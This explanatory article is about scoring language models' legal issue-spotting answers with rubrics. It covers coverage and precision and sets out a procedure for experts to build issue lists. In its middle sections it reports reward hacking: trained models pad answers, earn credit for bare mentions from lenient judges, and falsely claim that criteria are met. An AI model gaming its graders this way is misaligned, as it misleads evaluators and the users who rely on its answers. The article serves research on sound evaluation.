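# Scoring issue-spotting answers from language models for relevance and priority

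## Issue-spotting answers and the rubrics that score them

An issue-spotting task gives the writer a set of facts and asks which legal or professional questions they raise. Each distinct question is an *issue*, such as whether the parties formed a contract or whether the deadline for suing has passed. Law schools examine students this way, and clients pay lawyers for much the same work. Researchers and legal-technology companies now give the same tasks to large language models. The answers are free prose, so evaluators have to decide how to score them.

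In most scoring schemes, experts list the issues they expect in a good answer, and the score depends on how many of those issues the answer contains. This method is simple and easy to check, but an answer that mentions every issue in the textbook will include everything on the list. A client pays a lawyer to work out which two or three problems matter and which one is urgent.

### Issue-spotting in exams and in practice

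An issue-spotting exam question is usually a story, often a bizarre one. In *Why Do Law School Exams Look the Way They Do?*, Goldberg and Friedman defend the format by arguing that lawyers deal with stories every day. Someone tells the lawyer a story, and the lawyer has to translate it into legal language, give advice and predict how things may turn out.

Even a traditional issue-spotting question does not usually ask for "any issues that come to mind", according to Justia Verdict's *Ten Tips for Success on Law School Exams* (2024). CALI's *Taking an Exam* notes that some professors include irrelevant facts to test discernment. Cleveland State University's *The Law School Exam* (2019) advises students to identify the issues, prioritize them, and then organize them, and to star the ones that look most important.

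The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops licensing tests for US lawyers, treats this selection as part of the skill. The preliminary task list in NCBE's *Bar Exam Content Scope* (2023) starts with identifying the legal principles likely to affect the outcome of a matter, and then covers identifying the facts likely to be relevant or dispositive. The following sections use a similar concept, the *material issue*, which is an issue that could change the advice or the outcome on the given facts. The *decisive issue* is the material issue on which the outcome, or the urgent next step, depends.

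In practice the product is often a memo. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells research tools to lawyers, says that to produce one, a lawyer reads an unfamiliar complaint, identifies the relevant claims, researches the law, assesses the defences and turns all of it into something a client can use. Another common product is the due diligence report, which a buyer's lawyers write after reviewing the papers of the company their client wants to acquire. Bloomberg Law's *M&A Due Diligence Issues Reporting Template* lists 26 categories of material to organize such a review, from stock ledgers to environmental matters. The client pays for this broad review as well as the report, which is meant to be short. It explains the key issues and the next steps, and expressly leaves out much of what the lawyers read. Some buyers want only a "double red flag" report, which Wright Hassall's *The importance of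 due diligence in business transactions* describes as containing only the risks that could stop the deal or seriously hurt the buyer.

Court records give some idea of how few issues the parties can end up disputing. In *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), legal experts marked the disputed issues in 430 Chinese civil cases and found an average of 3.03 per case, with a maximum of seven. The writer of a first memo has to consider more issues, not yet knowing what the other side will contest, but an answer with twenty would have far more than any of these cases did.

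Human graders have long known that answers can raise issues that aren't there or miss ones that are. In the blog post *Judgment Calls in Grading Law School Exams*, a law professor imagines ten answers to a question with two major issues. One student opens with two issues that the facts do not raise, gets the law on them wrong, and then handles the real ones very well. Another writes the best treatment in the class of one issue and misses the other completely. The professor does not believe in grading these answers with a checklist of points, arguing that a checklist is objective but measures little that an employer would want to know. The professor instead asks how far one could rely on the writer as a colleague.

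Colleagues who grade that way disagree. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors in the United States graded the same set of essays without a common marking guide. One professor's grades correlated with those of the rest at only .58, where 1 would mean full agreement. Overall impressions can take account of good selection, but they vary a good deal with the grader, and nobody can hire enough professors to read every answer that a new model produces.

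### Rubrics, criteria and LLM judges

A *rubric* is a written scoring guide, and a *criterion* is one item in it, which an answer usually either meets or fails. Some rubrics apply the same general criteria to every task. The ones that matter most here are task-specific, meaning that an expert writes the criteria for one set of facts. A task-specific rubric is based on a *reference list* of the issues that experts expect in a good answer, with a weight for each. How experts decide what belongs on the list is a separate, hard question.

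An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers. Usually, the judge receives an answer and a criterion and returns a yes or a no, and ordinary code adds up the points. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 expert-written criteria, about 19 per question. The judge checks each criterion separately because a yes-or-no question about one sentence of law is easier to get right than a mark out of a hundred for the whole answer.

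A rubric can split one issue into several criteria. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a due diligence task from a fictional $458 million acquisition, with nine legal issues hidden in the documents. The rubric has 57 criteria, between four and nine for each issue, covering the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action.

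What an answer must do to get credit for an issue also matters. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), the judge makes two decisions about each issue: whether the response mentions it, and whether the response reaches the correct conclusion on it. Twenty correct conclusions are harder to fake than twenty mentions, because a mention takes only one line while a correct conclusion requires legal analysis.

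### Why legal benchmarks moved to task-specific rubrics

Older benchmarks did not require answers in free prose. *LegalBench* (2023) tests issue-spotting as classification. The model reads a post from a public legal aid forum and answers yes or no to whether it raises questions of welfare law. Software can grade these answers exactly and at almost no cost, but the question already names the issue, so the model doesn't have to find issues or decide which to leave out. Nagl reports a study that suggests recognizing a given issue and choosing which issues to raise can be very different skills. In that study, help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but had no effect on their essays.

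Many benchmarks that did ask for text scored it by its overlap with a reference text. ROUGE, the best-known measure, counts the words the two share. This works badly for legal issues, because "is the claim out of time?" and "has the limitation period expired?" are the same issue but share hardly any words. Xie and colleagues compared several automatic methods of matching a model's issues to the experts' issues, and measured each method's agreement with human judgement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached 0.178 and an LLM judge 0.668. Nagl notes that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21.

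LLM judges made it possible to grade meaning, at first by comparing responses with a model answer. The judge in *LEXam* (2025) assesses how well a response to a Swiss law exam matches the professor's solution. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, uses ten general dimensions alongside a reference solution. Unusually, it scores the completeness of the issues separately from *Schwerpunktsetzung* (setting emphasis), which German examiners treat as a distinct skill.

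Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLAWBENCH* that uniform criteria of this kind are too coarse for legal practice, and instead wrote about 12,500 rubric items for 850 questions. They illustrate the difference with an answer about a divorced couple's lottery winnings. A judge without the rubric gave it 76.5 points out of 80. A judge with the rubric gave it 49, partly because the answer argued fraud and never considered whether one party had acted under a serious misunderstanding. They chose this single example to make their case, but it shows how a judge can overlook a missed issue when an answer is well written.

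*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), from the legal AI company Harvey, used task-specific rubrics before most others did. According to Nagl, the leading legal benchmarks have adopted such rubrics with an LLM judge since 2025. The evidence for them is decent but not uniform. In a study of 87 student scripts from German exams, GPT-5 agreed more with human graders when it was given the sample solution, more still when it was given the grading scheme instead, and most when it was given both. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less.

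A rubric can fail to separate good answers from bad ones. The first rubric used for *LegalScope* (2026) was a checklist, and it produced a ceiling effect, with scores bunched near the top. A stricter regrade then penalized ordinary omissions too heavily, and the benchmark needed a third version.

### The coverage score, recall and precision

A *coverage rubric* gives a score equal to the share of expected items that the answer contains. If item *i* has weight *w* and *m* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, then

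$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the weights. *RAR^2* (2026) gives the general formula, and Chen and colleagues and Harvey use versions of it. All three also allow criteria with negative weights, which subtract points and are left out of the denominator. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between a task with five criteria and one with fifty. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives this reason for the division, in a setting where the score is also the reward used to train a model.

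Because the formula adds points together, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. A model in training can learn to do this.

Two older measures from information retrieval help show what coverage leaves out. *Recall* is the share of the reference list that an answer covers, and *precision* is the share of the answer's issues that are material. The counts needed for both are easy to collect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), an annotator checks each issue a model extracted from a judgment against their own list, marks it true or false, and then counts the issues the model missed. False issues lower precision, and missed issues lower recall. Xie and colleagues combine the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean.

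When every weight is 1, coverage is simply recall. Precision does not enter the formula at all.

### A claim with nine days left

We can compare the scoring designs using an invented case. A customer owes a software supplier $400,000. A valid clause in their contract bars any suit begun more than a year after the debt fell due, and nine days of that year remain. The customer denies that it accepted the software and says it has its own claim to set off against the price. The supplier also wants interest and its legal costs. The experts' reference list for this case has five issues worth 20 points in total.

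| Issue | Weight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | 10 | decisive |
| Disputed acceptance | 4 | secondary |
| Customer's set-off claim | 4 | secondary |
| Interest | 1 | minor |
| Legal costs | 1 | minor |

A contracts textbook would supply fifteen more issues, such as duress or mistake, but these facts raise none of them. There are five answers to score. For simplicity, the rubric has one criterion per issue, and an answer meets it by raising the issue. Every criterion has a weight of 1, so coverage here is the number of criteria an answer meets.

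| Answer | What it contains | Unweighted coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | time limit, acceptance, set-off | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Complete | all five issues, in order of weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 20 issues: acceptance 3rd, interest 5th, set-off 8th, time limit 12th, costs 17th | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | the same 20, with the five real issues first, in order of weight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
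| Missed | acceptance, set-off, interest, costs, in that order | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Missed scores 0.80 and Focused scores 0.60 on a plain count. A supplier who relies on Missed will learn about acceptance and set-off but may well spend the next two weeks negotiating and lose the claim, while one who relies on Focused will sue in time and may forget to ask for interest. Harvey describes its answer score as the percentage of lawyer-quality work that the model completes. Anyone who read the 0.80 that way would be badly misled, although Harvey would not score Missed by a plain count, because it gives more points to more important requirements and deducts points for irrelevant material. Measuring precision would not reveal the problem either, since everything in Missed is material.

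The count is also the same for Complete and the two exhaustive answers. Exhaustive lists the one fact that the supplier needs this week twelfth, below eight issues that do not arise. Sorting the list would help the reader a great deal but would not change the score.

The plain count is the baseline, and every remedy has to improve on it without breaking something else. That comes down to two demands.

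A sound scoring design gives no advantage to *enumeration gaming*, which means raising a score by listing many possible issues without judging which of them matter. Coverage rewards it, because an extra issue can raise the score but never lower it. A writer does not see the reference list in advance, so one with any doubt about what is on it does best to list all twenty issues. Exhaustive, sorted only ties with Complete at 1.00, despite its fifteen extra issues, because Complete already covers the whole reference list.

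Adding a true issue must not lower an answer's score. Some answers are long because the facts are complicated, and a competent client would want all of it. This is *legitimate completeness*. In the example, Complete differs from Focused by adding two minor issues, interest and costs, and should never score below it. Coverage meets this requirement, but some obvious remedies for padding do not. Deducting a fixed amount for every issue listed lowers the scores of the exhaustive answers, as it should, but it also penalizes Complete for its two minor issues. If the deduction is larger than the credit for a minor issue, Complete scores below Focused.

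## Why rubrics that count covered issues reward long lists

Under a coverage rubric, a wrong inclusion costs nothing. Suppose a writer thinks that an issue has a probability *p* of being on the list, where it would carry weight *w* out of a total of *W*. Listing it changes the expected score by

$$p \cdot \frac{w}{W} + (1-p) \cdot 0 = \frac{pw}{W}.$$

This is never negative, however small *p* is. In the supplier's case, suppose the writer gives each of the fifteen extra textbook issues a 2% chance of being on the list of five. Listing all fifteen raises the expected unweighted score by 15 × 0.02 / 5 = 0.06. A lawyer advising the supplier would leave them out, because they take time to read and could hide the deadline.

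Differences in effort make this worse, because meeting a criterion adds the same number of points however hard it is. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care scores the same as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the model may not have, while the reminder takes almost no effort.

Before training anything, the same paper measured the incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the score by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes are within the noise, since paraphrasing alone moved the score by 1.1. An answer that dropped its main advice but named one more checklist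 item could therefore score higher than the original.

### Training a model on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score goes up while the quality it is meant to measure goes down.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. In each field they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4,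 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no part in training, then graded the results.

A rising score can mislead because the judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or because the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the same responses with the same rubrics as the judge to isolate the judge's errors. They compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric to isolate the rubric's defects.

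### Judges that give credit for a bare mention

The weak judge made many errors, and the model learned to exploit them. At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

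Across all the runs they collected 53,447 of these wrong credits and used a language model to sort them by cause. In 21.1% of cases the judge checked only that the response was on the right broad topic, not that it made the specific claim. In another 32.9% the criterion had two parts and the response met only one. In 16.6% the response made the main claim without the required reason or qualification. A judge could easily make any of these errors when scoring legal answers. If a criterion requires the answer to say that the supplier has nine days left to sue, a lenient judge may give the point for "consider any limitation period". The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

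A response may also get credit for a claim that the work has been done. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose responses, as training went on, increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could give such responses high scores. A keyword search late in training flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses.

There is some evidence that LLM judges are also too lenient when grading legal answers. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Korean lawyers and language models graded the same answers issue by issue. The lawyers were told to accept any legally equivalent argument, but an LLM judge still credited more issues than they did because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. Lenient matching can raise scores substantially. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) measured how many of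 the legal issues raised by US Supreme Court justices also came up in simulated questions. Even the best models scored about half as well when the match had to be specific as when a broad topical match was enough.

Loose matching helps long lists in particular. In one task in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, the model writes 10 to 25 numbered questions, and the judge searches them for the best match to each rubric point. Each additional question gives the model another chance to match a point, which rewards writing all 25.

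### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Better judges solve only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the base model's on 500 prompts. A panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

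| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubric-free instructions may have helped the base model somewhat, because judges were supposed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. But the instructions did not call for marking down a long response that was fully accurate, and they left the overall score to the judges. Still, no physicians took part in this comparison, so it is direct evidence of what strong models prefer, not of what an expert would prefer.

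Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics reward. *Presence-based* criteria reward a response for containing something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, while *absence-based* criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules. In the 12,956 rubric items the researchers classified, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. This is probably because an expert can list what a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

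Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Some of the biggest gains were on criteria for content that is easy to add. The share met rose by 34.9 percentage points for safety disclaimers and 23.4 for topic mentions, compared with 12.5 for specific assertions of fact.

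Scoring against a reference list of legal issues gives credit only for what an answer includes, unless someone adds criteria for what it should leave out. For example, all five criteria in the supplier's rubric give credit for including something.

This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a rubric with more absence-based weight to see whether the problem went away. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did experiment with the reward, and attributes more of the problem to adding up separate criteria. It found the same reversal in medicine with a different small model. Training raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000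 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. When the researchers kept the wording of the training criteria but grouped them so that those in each group had to be met together, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

Halving the maximum response length during training made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved the score on the physicians' criteria, which was only 27.1. A model can fill a short answer with easy points too, so a word limit alone is unlikely to fix a coverage rubric.

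The reversal also does not happen in every domain. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model. In science, two such judges disagreed about the same 300 pairs of answers. One chose the trained model's longer and more complete answer in 262 pairs. The other chose it in 15 and the untrained model's in 151, with no clear winner in the rest. Some questions call for breadth, and reasonable judges can disagree about how much. A scoring scheme that treated every long answer as reward hacking would penalize answers that are long because the question requires it.

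### Hiding criteria at random during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make a rubric harder to exploit without changing it. They first measured how far the training score drifts from an independent one. Every 20 training steps, they graded the model's responses to a separate benchmark with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much to run.

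Both judges' scores for Yang and colleagues' largest medical model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Yang and colleagues treat the divergence, not the size of the gap, as the sign of reward hacking. If one judge were stricter by a constant amount, the two scores would still move together.

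With *rubric dropout*, the code removes a random share of the criteria at each training step before it calculates the reward. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. A stock format that satisfies "well-organized" earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing, so training reinforces it less.

Hiding about half the criteria modestly raised the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter models between steps 400 and 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose only a little in science, so the main effect was a smaller decline afterwards. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did worse than hiding none. Almost all of these figures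 come from single training runs.

The method works less well when several criteria in a rubric express the same requirement. If the code drops each of four such criteria with probability one half, it drops all four only one time in sixteen. This could matter for legal rubrics that split each issue into several criteria, as Harvey's does. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score.

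None of this makes irrelevant content costly. An issue that matches no criterion earns nothing and loses nothing, whichever criteria the code hides. If *f* is the share of criteria hidden, and *w* and *m* mean the same as in the coverage formula, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{points}] = (1-f)\sum_i w_i m_i.$$

Every answer's expected points shrink by the same factor, so a padded answer keeps any advantage it had. Yang and colleagues derive a similar result for the training signal. Before the final rescaling step, dropout on average changes only the signal's size, though it also adds some noise.

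Suppose the code hides two of the five criteria in the supplier's case and divides by the remaining weight. The average scores are the same as under the plain count, so Missed still scores higher than Focused. In two draws out of five, the hidden criteria include the time limit, and Missed gets a perfect score.

The stronger judge in this study also grades with a rubric, so its scores can show that the model fools the training judge less, but not that a reader would find less irrelevant material in the answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes training-time methods more broadly for not fixing defects in the rubric itself.

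### Does this carry over to legal issue lists?

The main experiments are all in medicine and science, and most use small models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the judge's errors grew in the same way. But there seems to be no published study that trains a model on a count of legal issues and then asks lawyers, without the rubric, whether its answers have improved. One reason may be that reinforcement learning in law has, according to *LexReward* (2026), relied almost entirely on final answers that are easy to check, such as the charge or a sum of money.

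The closest legal test is *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outcomes of Korean cases. The reward gave up to five points for the correct outcome, three for correct conclusions on the issues and two for covering the issues. After training, the model did better on outcomes and conclusions but covered fewer issues, despite the points for coverage.

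This does not show that lawyers' rubrics prevent padding. Coverage was worth only a fifth of the points, and an error on a smaller issue often came with an error on the larger one that depended on it. The researchers think the model learned to avoid doubtful issues for this reason. If so, raising a doubtful issue could indirectly lose points, which does not happen with a plain count. The result also comes from a single training run.

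Models learn to game other measures of legal writing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on surface features of legal text, and its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072 while its reward kept rising. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), part of the reward depended on whether the cited statutes were authentic. Conventional training earned more of that reward than an alternative schedule but did worse on the legal task, which the paper describes as reward hacking. Neither experiment used lists of issues, but both suggest that legal text is not immune to reward hacking.

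How much padding raises scores in law will probably depend on what the criteria require. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its edits in science, naming an item produced no detectable gain, because the criteria there require things like a derivation. A legal rubric that gives a point for raising the time limit is more like the medical rubrics, while one that requires the date the claim expires is more like the science ones. Stricter criteria would reduce the reward for bare mentions, but they might not stop answers from getting longer. Even in science, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the score by 10.8 points.

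## Drawing up the list of issues and deciding which are material

Coverage and precision scores are only as good as the reference list used to calculate them. If the experts overlook an issue, an answer that raises it looks padded, and if they include an immaterial one, an answer that sensibly leaves it out looks incomplete. No scoring formula can fix either mistake. The following procedure combines steps from several studies and adds a few that they left out.

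1. Decide what document the answer should be, who will read it and what the reader has to decide.
2. Ask at least two experts, and preferably three, to list the issues separately, without seeing each other's lists or any model's answer.
3. Merge the lists, combining entries that raise the same question in different words.
4. Ask every expert to rate every issue on the merged list as decisive, material or immaterial on these facts, and to give a reason.
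5. Let the experts discuss their disagreements, but keep the original ratings on file.
6. Once the answers are in, look for issues that are missing from the list. Experts rate these in the same way and add the valid ones, and every answer gets a new score.

### Why a memo can be broader than a brief

In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a man appealing a robbery conviction wanted his appointed lawyer to raise several claims. The lawyer rejected most of them, sent the client a letter listing seven claims he was considering, and argued three in the brief. The Court held that the Constitution does not require a lawyer to argue every nonfrivolous issue the client requests. It reasoned that a brief containing every arguable issue can bury the good ones, and quoted Justice Jackson's remark that legal contentions, "like the currency, depreciate through over-issue". It also cited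 a work on appellate practice which states that most cases present only one, two or three significant questions. Xie and colleagues found a similar number in Chinese civil courts, an average of about three disputed issues per case.

The decision is about the minimum the Constitution requires, and the justices disagreed about good practice. Justice Blackmun, who agreed only with the result, thought a lawyer should give the client an honest opinion and then argue whichever nonfrivolous claims the client insists on. So the case supports selecting among claims, but it doesn't settle whether the lawyer or the client should select them.

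The same lawyer, in the same case, listed seven claims in the letter to the client and three in the brief to the judges. If an evaluator scored the letter against the three claims in the brief, its precision would be 3/7, or 0.43, although nothing was wrong with the letter, which gave the client a chance to respond before the lawyer made the final choice of claims.

Lawyers who advise clients also have a duty to warn them of serious risks, even unlikely ones, which calls for more breadth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customer's set-off claim would cancel the whole $400,000 it owes the supplier. The supplier's lawyer should explain this risk before the supplier pays for a lawsuit, but would be unlikely to raise it in the supplier's brief. A research memo may therefore rightly cover more issues than a brief on the same facts, so the experts need to know which document their list is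 for.

### How likely must it be that an issue matters?

Even a memo can't cover every issue. Courts have faced the same problem in deciding what companies must tell their shareholders, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest of its business. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over facts the statement left out. The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

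The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low because managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help anyone decide. Under the Court's own test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding how to vote. The Court repeated this standard in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), as Perkins Coie's *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021) notes.

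Defining a material issue as one that *could* change the advice or the outcome has the same weakness if raters take it literally, because duress could in principle undo almost any contract. A better question for raters is whether there is a substantial likelihood, on these facts, that the client would consider the issue important in deciding what to do. Duress fails this test in the supplier's case because nothing suggests that anyone threatened the customer. Interest passes, even though the supplier would sue without it. The Court required only that a fact would have had actual significance in the shareholder's deliberations, not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

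Materiality also depends on what else the reader knows. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose his job at National, the 34% stake, and the fact that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. Given these disclosures, the Court would not hold that the omission was so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. An issue that mostly repeats another on the list may be immaterial for the same reason.

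However, the Court said that doubts about a fact's importance should be resolved in favour of disclosure, to protect the shareholders the rule is meant for. The statement would have been misleading if it had left out the 34% stake and the five directors, even if nobody could be certain whether National controlled TSC. Similarly, an unlikely risk belongs on the list if it would be serious and something in the facts points to it.

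This standard comes from securities law. It gives legal experts the same question to answer, but there seems to be no study of whether they agree more about issues when they use it.

### Listing issues separately and merging the lists

The best evidence on what happens when experts list issues independently comes from *From Judgments to Issues*. Two experts with doctorates in tax law first agreed on guidelines. They discussed ten Italian tax judgments together, annotated another ten separately, and talked through their differences. Each then read the same 20 judgments and listed the issues before looking at a model's output. This order is sensible. Nagl reports that graders tend to drift towards a grade they have already seen, and experts could easily drift towards a list in the same way.

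One expert found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of which were also on the longer list, so they disagreed only about the ten extra issues. Their F1 was high, at 88.1%. But if an evaluator had used the shorter list as the reference, the longer one would have had a precision of only 79%, and its author would have appeared to pad her answer, even though she was a specialist following guidelines she had helped to write. The task was also easier than issue-spotting, because a judgment explains what the judge decided and a client's story does not.

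The experts have to match issues by content rather than wording when they merge lists. This caused little trouble in the tax study, where fewer than five matches in the whole test set were ambiguous. Deciding how finely to divide the issues is harder. When Xie and colleagues built a database of 441 common issues in Chinese civil disputes, their experts combined overlapping entries and reworked those that were too broad or too specific.

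When every issue counts equally, the ranking of answers can depend on how finely the experts divide the issues. Suppose they split the supplier's time limit into three entries, making seven in total: whether the clause is valid, when the year began and when it ends. If Focused deals with all three, its coverage rises from 0.60 to 5/7, or 0.71, while Missed falls from 0.80 to 4/7, or 0.57. The ranking reverses although neither answer has changed. Before merging, experts should therefore agree on a rule for dividing issues, such as one entry for each question that could have its own answer and its own consequence for the client.

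### Lists taken from court judgments

Nagl reports that each question in PLAWBENCH, including its rubric, took about three expert hours to build. Extracting the issues from judgments takes less expert time. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* did this for 24,406 Korean judgments, in a dataset called LEGIT. A language model turned each judgment into a tree with the claim at the top, for example that an insurer must pay out after a death. Under the claim, the tree lists the arguments it depends on, such as whether the death was an accident and whether its cause was external, with the court's conclusion on each. The researchers then checked the 300 test cases by hand and corrected errors.

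Two groups of Korean lawyers used these lists to grade responses to 44 of the cases, and their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is a common minimum). The commercial models used as judges agreed with the lawyers at between 0.62 and 0.74, and a small open-weight model at only 0.20. These figures measure agreement on whether a response covers a listed issue and gets it right, but not whether the lawyers would have listed the same issues.

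A judgment also covers only what was still in dispute when the court decided. If the supplier sues two days before the time limit expires, the customer has no reason to argue that the claim is late, and the judgment may never mention the limit. A list extracted from that judgment would leave out the decisive issue in the supplier's first memo.

Hindsight can distort a list in the opposite direction too. Xie and colleagues gave their annotators the court's reasoning and decision, while the models saw only reconstructed versions of the claim and the defence. This suits a list meant to record what the court treated as disputed. But if the list will be used to assess advice, the experts should work from the same facts as the writer of the answer, or they may expect issues that nobody could have spotted at the time.

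### Rating materiality and recording disagreement

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) conducted the most direct study of whether people agree on relevance, *LePREC*. They collected 769 Malaysian contract cases and had GPT-4o summarize the facts and propose issues. Three legal scholars, each with at least 15 years of experience, helped develop the rule that a proposed issue is relevant only if it is directly tied to the main dispute or the core facts.

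The right list of issues depends on the stage a dispute has reached, which is another reason to define the task before anyone starts listing. In one example, a fire destroyed a warehouse full of security paper, and the insurers refused to pay because they suspected arson. By the time of the case in the dataset, the insurers were asking Malaysia's Federal Court to review its own earlier decision. GPT-4o proposed the issue of whether the policy covered the fire, but the experts marked it irrelevant because the court was not deciding it.

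Three annotators with backgrounds in Commonwealth law applied the rule separately. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.659. Since about 62% of the proposed issues were relevant, pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 84% of the issues on average. At that rate, two such experts would disagree on about three issues in a merged list of 20 candidates. The annotators could also see the issues from the actual judgment, which probably made agreement easier.

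Discussion can resolve some of these disagreements, for instance when one expert has overlooked a fact. Others will remain, and a majority vote would hide them. LLM judges are unlikely to reveal them. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Twenty-two of the 26 LLM judges gave scores in or near the range that fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. A simple solution is to mark an issue as optional when the experts remain split. Mentioning it then doesn't change an answer's score, and evaluators leave it out when they calculate precision.

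A fixed checklist of tests for relevance probably would not remove the disagreement. Wang and colleagues showed two experienced contract lawyers, one from China and one from Australia, a list of questions that might help them decide whether an issue is relevant. Both said they don't work through a set sequence of questions in practice, but they found the list useful for catching points they might have missed.

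### How well do models pick relevant issues?

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's precision was only 62%, which matches the share of its proposed issues that the experts accepted (607 of 975). They also describe the figure as the precision of leading models when selecting the relevant issues from the proposals, but that is a different task. To produce variety, they had GPT-4o propose issues from the first fact alone, then from the first two, and so on until it had all the facts. Some of the irrelevant issues may come from asking the model for issues before giving it all the facts.

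The prompt can have a large effect on precision. *From Judgments to Issues* used a prompt for DeepSeek V3 which stated that a judgment typically has one or two main issues. The model extracted 30 issues from the 20 shared judgments, and both experts accepted 28 of them, a precision of 93%. But it found only 60% of one expert's issues and 76% of the other's. The tasks are too different to compare the two models, but a model that seems unable to tell which issues are material may only be following a request for breadth.

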